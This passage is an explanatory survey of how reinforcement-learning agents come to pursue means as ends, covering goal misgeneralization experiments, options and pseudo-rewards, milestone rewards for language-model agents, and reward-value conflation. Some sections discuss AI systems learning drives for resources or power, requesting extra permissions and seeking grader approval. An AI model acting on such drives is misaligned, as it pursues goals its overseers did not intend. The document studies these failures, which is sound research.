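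Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as the one to take. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size worked 28% and 4% of the time, respectively. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the world. When a planned route runs into an obstacle, the network removes the last few steps, and another route can replace it.

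"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent was trained, and the finished agent may still plan. Such an agent can adapt in ways that a table of stored values cannot. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the Sokoban agent changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level. But the agent does not consult the reward when it plans. If the designers began to reward it for keeping boxes off the targets, it would presumably continue planning routes to the targets until further training changed its weights. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in other environments.

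A network that plans may not act on its plan. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move each layer of Leela's network favoured. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network played another, even though its look-ahead was working normally. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The last few layers tended to favour safer positions. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

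The search that produces the network's training targets favored the winning move over safe play in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move. In 97% of cases, the network's own value estimate was also higher after the winning move than after the move it played. Safe play is usually a good way to win at chess, so the network probably learned a general preference for it that carried over to positions where it was a mistake.

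Safety matters in chess only because it helps a player win, but this network's learned preference for safety overrode its calculation of how to win. This resembles a means displacing an end. However, a simple bias towards quiet moves would have the same effect, and the experiments, which tested the causes in only one network, do not show that it was pursuing safety as a goal.

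## How learned value carries over to unfamiliar situations

Almost every chess position after the opening moves is new, so a network like Leela's has to judge each one by what it shares with positions from training. A table of stored values cannot do this. The agent in the corridor had one entry for the start and one for the key, and neither would apply in a different building.

### Values attached to features

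Most modern agents use function approximation, in which the agent calculates a value from features of the state instead of looking it up. In the simplest version, each feature has a size x_i(s) in state s and a weight w_i, and the value is the weighted sum:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

TD learning then adjusts the weights instead of the entries in a table:

w_i ← w_i + α δ x_i(s)

As before, δ is the TD error and α is the step size. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature, so the weight of an absent feature stays the same.

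Suppose one feature is whether the agent is holding a key. Its weight rises whenever things go better than expected while the agent holds one. The same weight applies everywhere, so the agent will value a key even in a building it has never entered, which is usually a good guess. If the agent then unlocks a chest that someone has emptied, the weight falls, and the agent values keys less everywhere, even where the chests are full.

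A deep network also learns its own features, so its designers don't choose them and often don't know what they are. This makes it hard to predict which features of a successful situation the network will assign value to.

### Five keys and two chests

Suppose an agent plays a series of mazes, each with some keys and some chests. A key opens any one chest and is then used up, and each chest pays 10. Without discounting, the value of a maze is 10 times the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. In training there are never more keys than chests, so a simpler rule, "10 per key", fits perfectly:

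| | Keys | Chests | True value | "10 per key" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Training | 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Training | 4 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| New maze | 5 | 2 | 20 | 50 |

Both rules give zero error throughout training, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. With five keys and two chests, the simpler rule predicts a value of 50, but the true value is 20. An agent that used this rule would choose this maze over one with three keys and three chests, which is worth 30.

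A learner whose only features are the numbers of keys and chests will end up with the simpler rule, because no other pair of weights fits varied training mazes. A third feature, the number of surplus keys, would let it do better. With a weight of −10 on surplus keys, the prediction for the new maze would be 10 × 5 − 10 × 3 = 20. But training includes no surplus keys, so the update rule multiplies every error by zero and this weight stays at its starting value. The agent therefore doesn't learn when keys are useless, even though its features let it represent this.

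The prediction of 50 was never right for this maze, so it is not a stale value. The world and the reward haven't changed, and "10 per key" is still correct for every maze the agent trained on.

### Keys and chests in a trained network

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on almost the same problem. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on.

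The agent moved through a maze, seeing only the pixels on the screen. It picked up any key it came across, and if it reached a chest while carrying a key, the chest opened and used up the key. Only opening chests gave a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent succeeded more often at collecting keys than at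 opening chests, and because collecting keys went along with reward in training.

This experiment is their closest parallel to the miser, because keys were a means to the reward and the agent kept pursuing them after they stopped helping. But they didn't measure the critic's values in these mazes. The network may have assigned a high value to extra keys, or its policy may simply have steered the agent toward anything that looked like a key. Either explanation fits the agent's attempts to collect keys from the display.

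The mistake also had a fairly small effect on the agent's return. Collecting surplus keys only delayed the agent, and with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of the remaining chests by about 2%.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues measured the critic in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

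The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually went past the coin to the end of the level. Coins had some influence on its behaviour, because it missed them less often than an agent that couldn't see them would have.

Langosco and colleagues tested what affected the critic's value estimates by comparing its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

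The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

This disagreement could arise even though the critic's values shape the policy in actor-critic training. Moving right was a good action almost everywhere during training, and the policy never had to learn where to stop because every episode ended when the agent reached the coin by the wall. Even researchers who could read a network's stored values perfectly might therefore be wrong about what its policy would pursue.

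### Means and cues

The end wall, like the lamp beside the chest in the corridor, predicted the reward without helping to bring it about, so it was a cue rather than a means. Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues also involved cues. In one, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the other, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

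Moving right in CoinRun is harder to classify. It was a means in the training levels, because the agent had to move right to reach the coin, but right was also just the direction where the coin lay.

These experiments are good evidence that networks come to pursue things that coincided with reward in training. They are much weaker evidence that means are especially likely to become ends, because networks can also come to pursue useless cues. Even in the mazes with keys, the network may have pursued keys for their own sake from the start, since nothing shows that it first pursued them for the sake of chests and later lost that connection.

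Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test whether an agent is heading for some goal or following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. The test compares these two explanations of the agent's path. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, they generated paths that always led to the goal's old location, wherever the goal now was. The test gave these paths a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. It gave about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they happened to join a memorized route. They scripted these paths because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the test doesn't show whether the key-collecting agent had a goal.

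### How much variety corrects the mistake

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which the agent kept learning on the changed levels without any information about reward there.

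The surplus-key feature shows how such training can work. Suppose the agent has a weight of 10 on keys and 0 on surplus keys when it first plays the maze with five keys and two chests. It predicts 50 but earns 20, so its error is −30. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on keys falls by 0.01 × 30 × 5 = 1.5, to 8.5, and the weight on surplus keys falls by 0.01 × 30 × 3 = 0.9, to −0.9. The next ordinary mazes raise the weight on keys again but don't change the weight on surplus keys. With enough mazes of both kinds, the weights settle at 10 and −10, and the agent values only as many keys as there are chests to open.

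Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many such mazes a network needs. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the others had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with cheese in the corner of the maze, but only 1% in a task with cheese on a dish.

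They also prove that training may not remove a wrong goal that fails in only a small share of training mazes. Suppose each maze has a score from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal fails in only 1% of training mazes. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may stop at this agent's policy. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

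One remedy is to train more on mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best possible score. If training could keep the worst regret low across all possible mazes, the agent could not do badly in any of them by pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this approach usually helped in practice. Every version they tried worked when the cheese was in the corner in 99% of the underlying mazes and elsewhere in only 1%.

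In the mazes with keys, however, one version did worse than ordinary training. It used the highest score any agent had achieved in each maze during training as an estimate of the best possible score. When there were few chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance, so the estimate didn't show how badly they were doing. With the true best scores, the same method worked well at every share the researchers tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

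All of these remedies except the 2023 one require designers to create situations in which the means or cue is useless, and to reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy with keys and coins, because everyone knows what the agent should pursue and what it might pursue by mistake.

### Means that help with almost everything

A key helps an agent do one thing, while money, information and open options help with many. Researchers call these means convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different ultimate aims would all have reason to pursue them. Function approximation gives such means another advantage, because their weights rise in every task where they are present.

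Suppose an agent trains equally on ten jobs. For each job it has money and the right tool, and it earns 10. It predicts its earnings by adding the weights of whatever it has, with one weight for money and one for each tool, all starting at zero. Every job raises the weight on money, but only one job raises the weight on each tool, so the weight on money grows ten times as fast. Learning stops when the weights on money and the right tool add up to 10, at about 9.1 for money and 0.9 for each tool. If the agent had trained on a single job, both weights would have been 5. In an eleventh job, where it has money but no tool, the agent expects to earn 9.1, although money alone has never earned it anything.

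Some forecasts assume that something like this could happen in powerful AI systems. Kokotajlo suggests that such a system might develop a kind of boredom, as well as drives for knowledge and resources, since repetitive situations are often traps that an agent has to break out of. But he notes that such goals are rather specific compared with other proxies. For example, he imagines a system that learned to use a computer by playing thousands of games and now has the goal of raising any number that looks like a score. Adding a score counter to its workplace chat program would distract it from its work.

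The objection seems right. Many features correlate with reward in training, and a feature can do so without being widely useful. The forecast's credences for proxies cover all such features together, so they are little evidence about resources in particular. The same three forecasters put the probability that the system would have different goals in different circumstances at 80%, 90% and 80%. If it does, a learned drive for resources might appear only in situations that resemble those in which resources were useful.

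### Strategies that spread through varied training

Habits can spread in a similar way in language models trained by GRPO, even though these models don't learn a value for money or any other feature. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, under which selection makes a trait more common if the trait correlates with success, whether or not it contributes to that success.

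In the earlier group of eight answers, training weighted the two correct ones by +0.75 and the six wrong ones by −0.25. Suppose the model asked for extra permissions in both correct answers and in two of the wrong ones. The weights for asking add up to 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, so the model will ask more often. If it had asked in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the weights would add up to zero and this group would have no effect on the habit. In the paper's simulation, a trait that never affected the reward rose when it was positively correlated with the quality of the actions and fell when it was negatively correlated, but it could not change if it never appeared in any action.

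*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure. If a model practises ten tasks 1,000 times each instead of one task 10,000 times, a trick that works on only one task gets a tenth of the practice. A strategy that works on all ten still gets practised 10,000 times, so more varied training should favour it even if the total amount of training stays the same.

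*Physics of RL*, a simple mathematical model of the same process, gives a similar result under two main assumptions. The general strategy must start with an advantage on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. If training is varied enough, the strategy can then take over even if it is rare at first. The model's example is an AI that reasons about how its work will be graded, but the author notes that the argument could equally apply to seeking power as a means.

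Those assumptions may not hold. One reader objected that a general strategy might depend on the task-specific skills, in which case improving those skills directly could be more efficient. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, so training that favours general strategies need not favour worrying ones. There is little evidence yet from real language models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for a growing tendency to please the grader in Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported elsewhere.

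### When varied training teaches the limits of a means

More varied training can also make the agent value money less. In the ten jobs, money and the right tool always came together, so the agent could not tell which of them mattered. If it also sometimes has money but no tool, and earns nothing, the only weights that fit everything it has seen are 10 for each tool and 0 for money. Adding tasks can therefore exaggerate the value of a means, if the means always comes before success in them, or teach the agent its limits, if they include situations where the means doesn't help.

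Training probably does little to correct an agent that gathers resources it doesn't need, because extra resources are seldom useless and gathering too many usually does little harm. Suppose spare money is useless in 1% of training tasks, and gathering it in those tasks lowers the score by 5%. An agent that always gathers it loses only 0.05% on average, which training could easily fail to correct. The more widely useful a means is, the fewer chances the agent has to learn when to stop pursuing it.

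Training may do more to limit the pursuit of information. If developers penalize long reasoning, a language model receives slightly less reward each time it works out more than it needs to answer a question, so it gets frequent practice in stopping.

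## Subgoals that carry their own rewards

In the corridor, the agent came to value the key only because the key led to the chest. A designer can also split a long task into parts and reward the agent for finishing each one, even if that part earns nothing in the task itself. Researchers call this a pseudo-reward. Pseudo-rewards are common in hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among courses of action as well as single steps.

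### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such a course of action an option. An option specifies where it may start, which policy it follows, and how likely it is to stop in each state. For example, an option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door. Its policy would be to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would stop once the door was open. The agent would then choose another option.

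Suppose the corridor is now longer, with the key three steps from the start and the chest one step beyond the key. The agent has an option for fetching the key, which can start anywhere before the key and ends at the key. The agent has to learn both when to choose this option and how to carry it out.

To learn when to choose it, the agent uses a version of the TD rule that covers several steps at once. If option o starts in state s, earns a discounted reward of r over k steps and stops in state s′, the update is

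Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where the maximum is the value of the best option available at s′. Fetching the key earns nothing along the way and takes three steps, and the key is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the value of choosing the option at the start is therefore 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The agent learns how to carry it out using a second set of values. The designer gives a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the key, and the agent learns from this by the ordinary TD rule. The places three, two and one steps from the key end up with values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In Sutton and colleagues' version, this second set of values also includes any ordinary reward the agent earns on the way, but no reward from after the option stops.

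If someone empties the chest, the value of choosing the option falls over the next few trips, and the agent stops choosing it. The inner values stay at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 however often the agent finds the chest empty. They remain accurate because reaching the key still earns the pseudo-reward they predict. So the key is an end inside the option but a means at the level above. The agent permanently keeps the skill of pursuing keys, but uses it only when the upper-level values predict that keys will lead to reward.

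Designers use options mainly to save computation. Sutton and colleagues gave a planner options for walking to the doorways of a four-room building. After four rounds of calculation, the planner had nearly correct values for every square. With single steps alone, it would have had values only for squares within three steps of the goal.

### The nearest exit

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* presents a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks, which can have subtasks of their own. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, what actions it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each way it could end.

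Dietterich's main example is a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to another square. The taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for a delivery. In one position, it needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up and eight more to deliver them, so the position is worth 20 − 10 = 10. An ordinary table would store only the 10, but MAXQ stores −1 for the move, −1 for the pickup and 12 for the delivery (20 − 8). If the reward for a delivery fell from 20 to 5, only the last number would have to change, to −3. The agent therefore keeps some record of where the value came from.

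Adding the pseudo-rewards to the ordinary rewards would "contaminate" these numbers, as Dietterich puts it, and the agent would solve a different problem. MAXQ avoids this by keeping two estimates for each subtask. The first includes the pseudo-reward, and the agent uses it to choose actions inside the subtask. The second predicts only the ordinary reward those actions will earn, and the agent uses it at the level above to decide whether the subtask is worth doing.

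Even with separate records, an agent can do a subtask well and the whole task badly. Dietterich describes a robot in a room with two doors that has to reach a goal in the next room. Each move costs 1 point. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The programmer defines a subtask of leaving the room and sets the pseudo-reward to 0 for both doors. Suppose the robot is three moves from the upper door and one from the lower:

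| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The robot learns to leave by the lower door because that is the quickest way to finish the subtask, so it takes two more moves than necessary to reach the goal.

This behaviour is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses. It is not hierarchically optimal, because it does not earn the most total reward that the division into subtasks allows. The robot could leave by the upper door without breaking the programmer's rules, but nothing in the subtask gives it a reason to.

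The programmer can correct this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, which are the true values of being there. The robot then compares −3 − 2 = −5 with −1 − 6 = −7 and takes the upper door. But to choose these numbers, the programmer needs to know how the rest of the task will go. Dietterich discusses an earlier method of guessing them, solving the task, correcting the guesses and repeating, but it is not always faster than solving the whole task without subtasks. In his experiments, he usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 for good endings and to a large penalty, such as −100, for bad ones. He also warns that it is easy to create an agent that loops forever by defining a subtask's goal carelessly.

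Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets the agent solve a subtask without considering what the subtask is for. The agent can then reuse the solution elsewhere and leave out irrelevant facts. While the taxi is fetching a passenger, for example, the passenger's destination doesn't matter. If MAXQ kept every fact in every subtask, it would need 14,000 stored numbers for the taxi, compared with 3,000 for an ordinary table. Ignoring the wider purpose saves a lot of computation, but it also makes the robot take the wrong door.

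### Interrupting an option

Suppose the agent has taken one step towards the key when it learns that the chest is empty. A coin worth 3 is still available through the start's other exit, now two steps away. If the agent turns round immediately, it can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it has to finish the option first, it walks two steps to the key and four back to the coin, so it can expect only 0.9⁵ × 3, or about 1.77. An agent that must run every option to completion therefore keeps pursuing the key until it gets there, even though the upper level no longer gives the key any value.

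To avoid this, the agent can check at every step whether choosing again has a higher value than continuing the option, and stop the option if it does. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected reward from any state, and raises it wherever there is some chance of an interruption. An agent that interrupts only once acts as it would have anyway until that point, then switches to something with a higher value, so it does better than if it had continued. The same reasoning applies to each later interruption.

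In one of their simulations, an agent crossed an open space using options that each led to one of seven landmarks. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark and 474 when it could interrupt an option and cut the corner. The best possible route took 425 steps. In another simulation, the agent had to push an object along a line and bring it to rest at position 2, with one option for stopping at position 1 and another for stopping at position 2. It took more than 200 steps when it completed the first option, because the object had to slow almost to a halt midway, and 121 steps when it could interrupt options.

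The proof assumes that the agent's values are correct for its original way of choosing. An agent that still values the key at 10 has no reason to turn round. To interrupt its options, an agent also needs upper-level values for every place along the way, while one that always finishes its options needs them only where options start and stop. Dietterich notes that learning the extra values takes more exploration, computation and memory. An agent might therefore do better to accept some inertia, for the same reason it might accept some stale values.

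The shopper who gave up the trip for chocolate had interrupted an option. People may not always check so promptly whether to continue. The review *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes the psychologist William James's theory that people deliberate only now and then, mainly to select and start habitual actions. If he was right, someone could easily continue a habitual action after the reason for it had gone, until they next stopped to think.

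### Evidence for pseudo-rewards in the brain

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) looked for signs of pseudo-reward in people playing a simple video game. Players used a joystick to steer a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trials, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

Some jumps put the package further from the truck but closer to the house, so the whole route stayed the same length. Someone who only valued completing the delivery would have lost nothing, but someone with a pseudo-reward for reaching the package should have a negative prediction error. In the researchers' model, the inner value is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps to the package. A jump from four steps away to seven would lower it from about 0.66 to 0.48 and leave the value of the delivery unchanged. For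 comparison, the researchers also included jumps that moved the package without changing either distance.

Nine people played while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Jumps that put the package further away produced a more negative voltage than the comparison jumps (p < 0.01), much like the response that usually follows a disappointing result. Another 30 people played in a brain scanner. Their anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to bad news about ordinary rewards, was more active when the predicted error was larger. This held after the researchers accounted for how far the package had moved on the screen. In an experiment with 14 people, the package jumped closer to the truck instead. Activity increased in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpected rewards, but not in the left.

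The researchers also tested whether people simply found it rewarding to collect packages, which would explain these results without a pseudo-reward. They let 22 people choose between two packages at different distances. People strongly preferred the package with the shorter total route (p < 0.001), but the distance to the package had no detectable effect on their choices (p = 0.43). The brain therefore seems to track progress towards the package, while people choose between packages according to the whole delivery. A subgoal should work this way if it is an end inside an option and a means at the level above.

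The evidence is suggestive, but the groups were small and these brain regions respond to many things besides prediction errors. A jump also attracts attention. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues give several reasons why attention alone doesn't explain their results, but accept that its role needs more study. The players had already learned the game, so the experiments do not show that people use the signal to learn how to reach a subgoal. Because every delivery required the package, we also don't know whether the players would have kept collecting packages if deliveries were no longer rewarded.

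### Keeping the main reward inside the subtask

Pseudo-rewards can also make an agent ignore penalties on the way to a subgoal. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 point for reaching a goal in the other. It loses 1 point for each step in an area between the start and the hallway. If the subtask is to reach the hallway as quickly as possible, the agent learns to walk straight through this area.

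In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent still receives all the ordinary rewards and penalties. When it stops, it also receives a stopping value, which is

estimated value of s + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

Here xᵢ(s) is the size of the subtask's feature, such as being in the hallway, wᵢ is the feature's current weight, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it has had. The second term is therefore a bonus for stopping where the feature is strong.

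The subgoal has to be worth more inside the option than outside it, at least some of the time. Without this bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and the agent would learn nothing new from it. The bonus lets the agent practise for times when the feature is more valuable than it is now. For example, if someone fills the chest on some days and empties it on others, the agent can use the key's value on a day when the chest is full to learn how to fetch keys efficiently.

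The size of the bonus determines how much penalty the agent will accept to reach the subgoal. Sutton and colleagues tried several values of the hallway's weight, w̄ᵢ. With a weight of 1, the agent went around the penalty area, and with a weight of 100 it went straight through. Suppose the safe route takes 12 steps and the direct one takes 6, including 4 with a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving six steps earlier adds about 5.6% of the stopping value to the agent's discounted return. If the stopping value is 1, the direct route gains the agent about 0.06 points and loses it about 3.9 in penalties. If the stopping value is 100, the gain is about 5.6 points, which is more than the penalties.

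With a weight of 1, the option could even lead the agent away from the hallway, its subgoal. When the agent started in the second room near the goal, it went to the goal instead of back to the hallway because, given the distances, the goal's reward was worth more than the bonus. The agent would not have learned to do this from a subtask that rewarded only reaching the hallway.

Sutton and colleagues then gave a planner a model of each option. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single steps alone, while the shortest-path option slowed it slightly. In a larger grid with four rooms and some random movement, reward-respecting options again gave the fastest planning, although single steps alone eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value. These grids were small, so the results may not hold for harder problems. A reward-respecting option can also become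 outdated. If the penalty area moved, the agent would need more training before the option avoided the new location.

### Milestones for language-model agents

Developers have recently begun to use similar rewards to train language models on long tasks, such as shopping on a website. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the performance of current agents falls sharply as tasks get longer and more complex, and proposes giving them feedback at milestones. Earlier methods, including VSC-RL (Wu and colleagues, 2025), also divided tasks into intermediate objectives, but according to the paper, their training is often unstable.

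Milestones help most when an agent rarely finishes a task. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to find an egg, heat it and put it on a table, and earns 1 point only if it does all of this. If all four attempts in a group fail, the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. But if two of them earn a milestone point for picking up the egg, those two score 1 against a group average of 0.5. Training then makes the steps that led to the egg more likely.

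*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) introduces BEACON, a more elaborate method that splits each attempt into segments at its milestones, adjusts the rewards within each segment, and estimates at two scales how good the agent's actions were. It detects milestones from changes in the environment, so people don't have to label them. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a milestone could be picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it is moving to a page that brings the agent closer to the product it has to buy.

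How a milestone is defined affects what the agent could learn to pursue. Getting closer to the right product is useful by definition, as long as the agent still has to buy that product. Picking up an egg is useful only in some tasks, so if the agent earned a point for it in every task, training could teach it to pick up eggs even when the task doesn't require them.

MAXQ guards against this because the level above uses a record that leaves out the pseudo-reward. If a single network learns from both milestone and final rewards, both change the same weights, so there may be no separate upper level that can stop choosing the subgoal when it becomes useless. The network could still learn when a milestone matters, especially if its training includes tasks where reaching it doesn't help.

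Researchers could test this by training one agent with milestone rewards and another with only final rewards, until both could do the egg task reliably. They could then start both agents in a kitchen where a hot egg is already on the table. If only the agent trained with milestone rewards went to fetch another egg, those rewards would be the likely cause.

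## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as if it were the end

An agent has a reason to reach a state with a high stored value, but not to stay there. In the corridor, an agent standing at the key can open the chest now, which is worth 10, or wait one step and then open it, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The key's value is only a prediction of the chest's reward, and waiting delays that reward, so the agent moves on.

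Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to find the key, and pays it c for every step that it begins there. If the agent waits for ever, it earns c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c. If it leaves at once, it earns c for that step and 10 for the chest. Waiting is better if

10c > c + 10,

which is true once c exceeds about 1.11. A reward of about a ninth of the key's value is therefore enough to keep the agent at the key for good. A more patient agent needs even less. With γ = 0.99, waiting for ever is worth 100c, and the threshold falls to about 0.1.

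Experience corrects many stale values, but it won't correct this mistake, because the mistake is in the reward. If c is 2, the agent's stored value for the key rises to 20, which accurately predicts what the agent will earn by waiting.

Rewarding the agent only once for reaching the key would not keep it there, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which course of action an agent prefers. If the chest is empty and the other exit leads to a coin worth 3, a single bonus of 4 at the key would send the agent to the key in every episode. Pseudo-rewards inside an option avoid this as long as the level above ignores them.

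### A little value mixed into the reward

Few designers would pay an agent the full value of an intermediate state, but some of that value can get into the reward by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward and value. Let r be the reward that expresses what people want for its own sake, and V\* the value of each state under the best policy. The agent trains on a proxy reward, r̂. The proxy conflates reward and value if, after rescaling it and adding a constant, it equals

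(1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. Rescaling and constants make no difference because they don't change which policy is best. The policies here run for ever, and the best one earns the highest average reward per step.

One might expect such a proxy to be fairly harmless, since it rewards the agent for being where people would want it to be on the way to the goal. Marklund and colleagues show that this is not always true, using an example with three states:

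| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε | Remains there |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains there |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The best policy is always to move. A round trip then takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step.

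Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward only at the instrumental goal, where it gives x instead of −1. Staying there gives x per step, and a round trip averages (20 + x)/17 per step, so staying gives more proxy reward once x exceeds 1.25. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have.

With these numbers, a proxy of 87% reward and 13% value is enough to cause this. By Theorem 1, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The degree required is then roughly ε + 1/M, so if M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, about 0.2% is enough.

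Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The agent cannot often visit high-reward states, and it can often visit some state with high value but a reward well below average. The corridor meets both, because opening the chest ends the episode and the agent can stand at the key indefinitely. In the three-state example, if the agent could leave the common state whenever it tried, a round trip would take only three steps and x would have to exceed 10 to keep the agent in place.

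The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments that meet the two conditions, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They consider their definition too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The result also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, which may not happen.

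Conflation also differs from the five steps, in which an agent comes to pursue its own former means as an end. In conflation, the means was one that people used, and the agent pursues it as an end from the start because training rewards it. An ordinary TD learner stores values separately from rewards, so a high value doesn't become a reward unless someone feeds it back as one.

### Learning rewards from people's choices

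Designers can put value into the reward without meaning to. They often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. The usual method assumes that people choose according to the total reward within each clip. But people also consider what could happen after a clip ends. If one clip ends at the key and another in the empty room, someone who knows about the chest will prefer the first, although neither clip contains any reward.

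Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people add the value of a clip's last state to the rewards on the way there. Suppose two clips begin in the same place, last one step, and end in states s and s′. Everything before the last state is the same, so the probability that someone prefers the first clip is

σ(V(s) − V(s′)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The usual method fits the same choices with

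σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)).

With enough data the two probabilities match, so r̂(s) − r̂(s′) must equal V(s) − V(s′). By Theorem 2, if the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the corridor, if the method gave the empty room a reward of 0, it would give the key a reward of 10, nine times the reward needed to keep the agent there. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the agent would get stuck whenever the terminal goal was worth more than about 1.08.

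Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the method would learn a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues expect the agent to get stuck in that case too.

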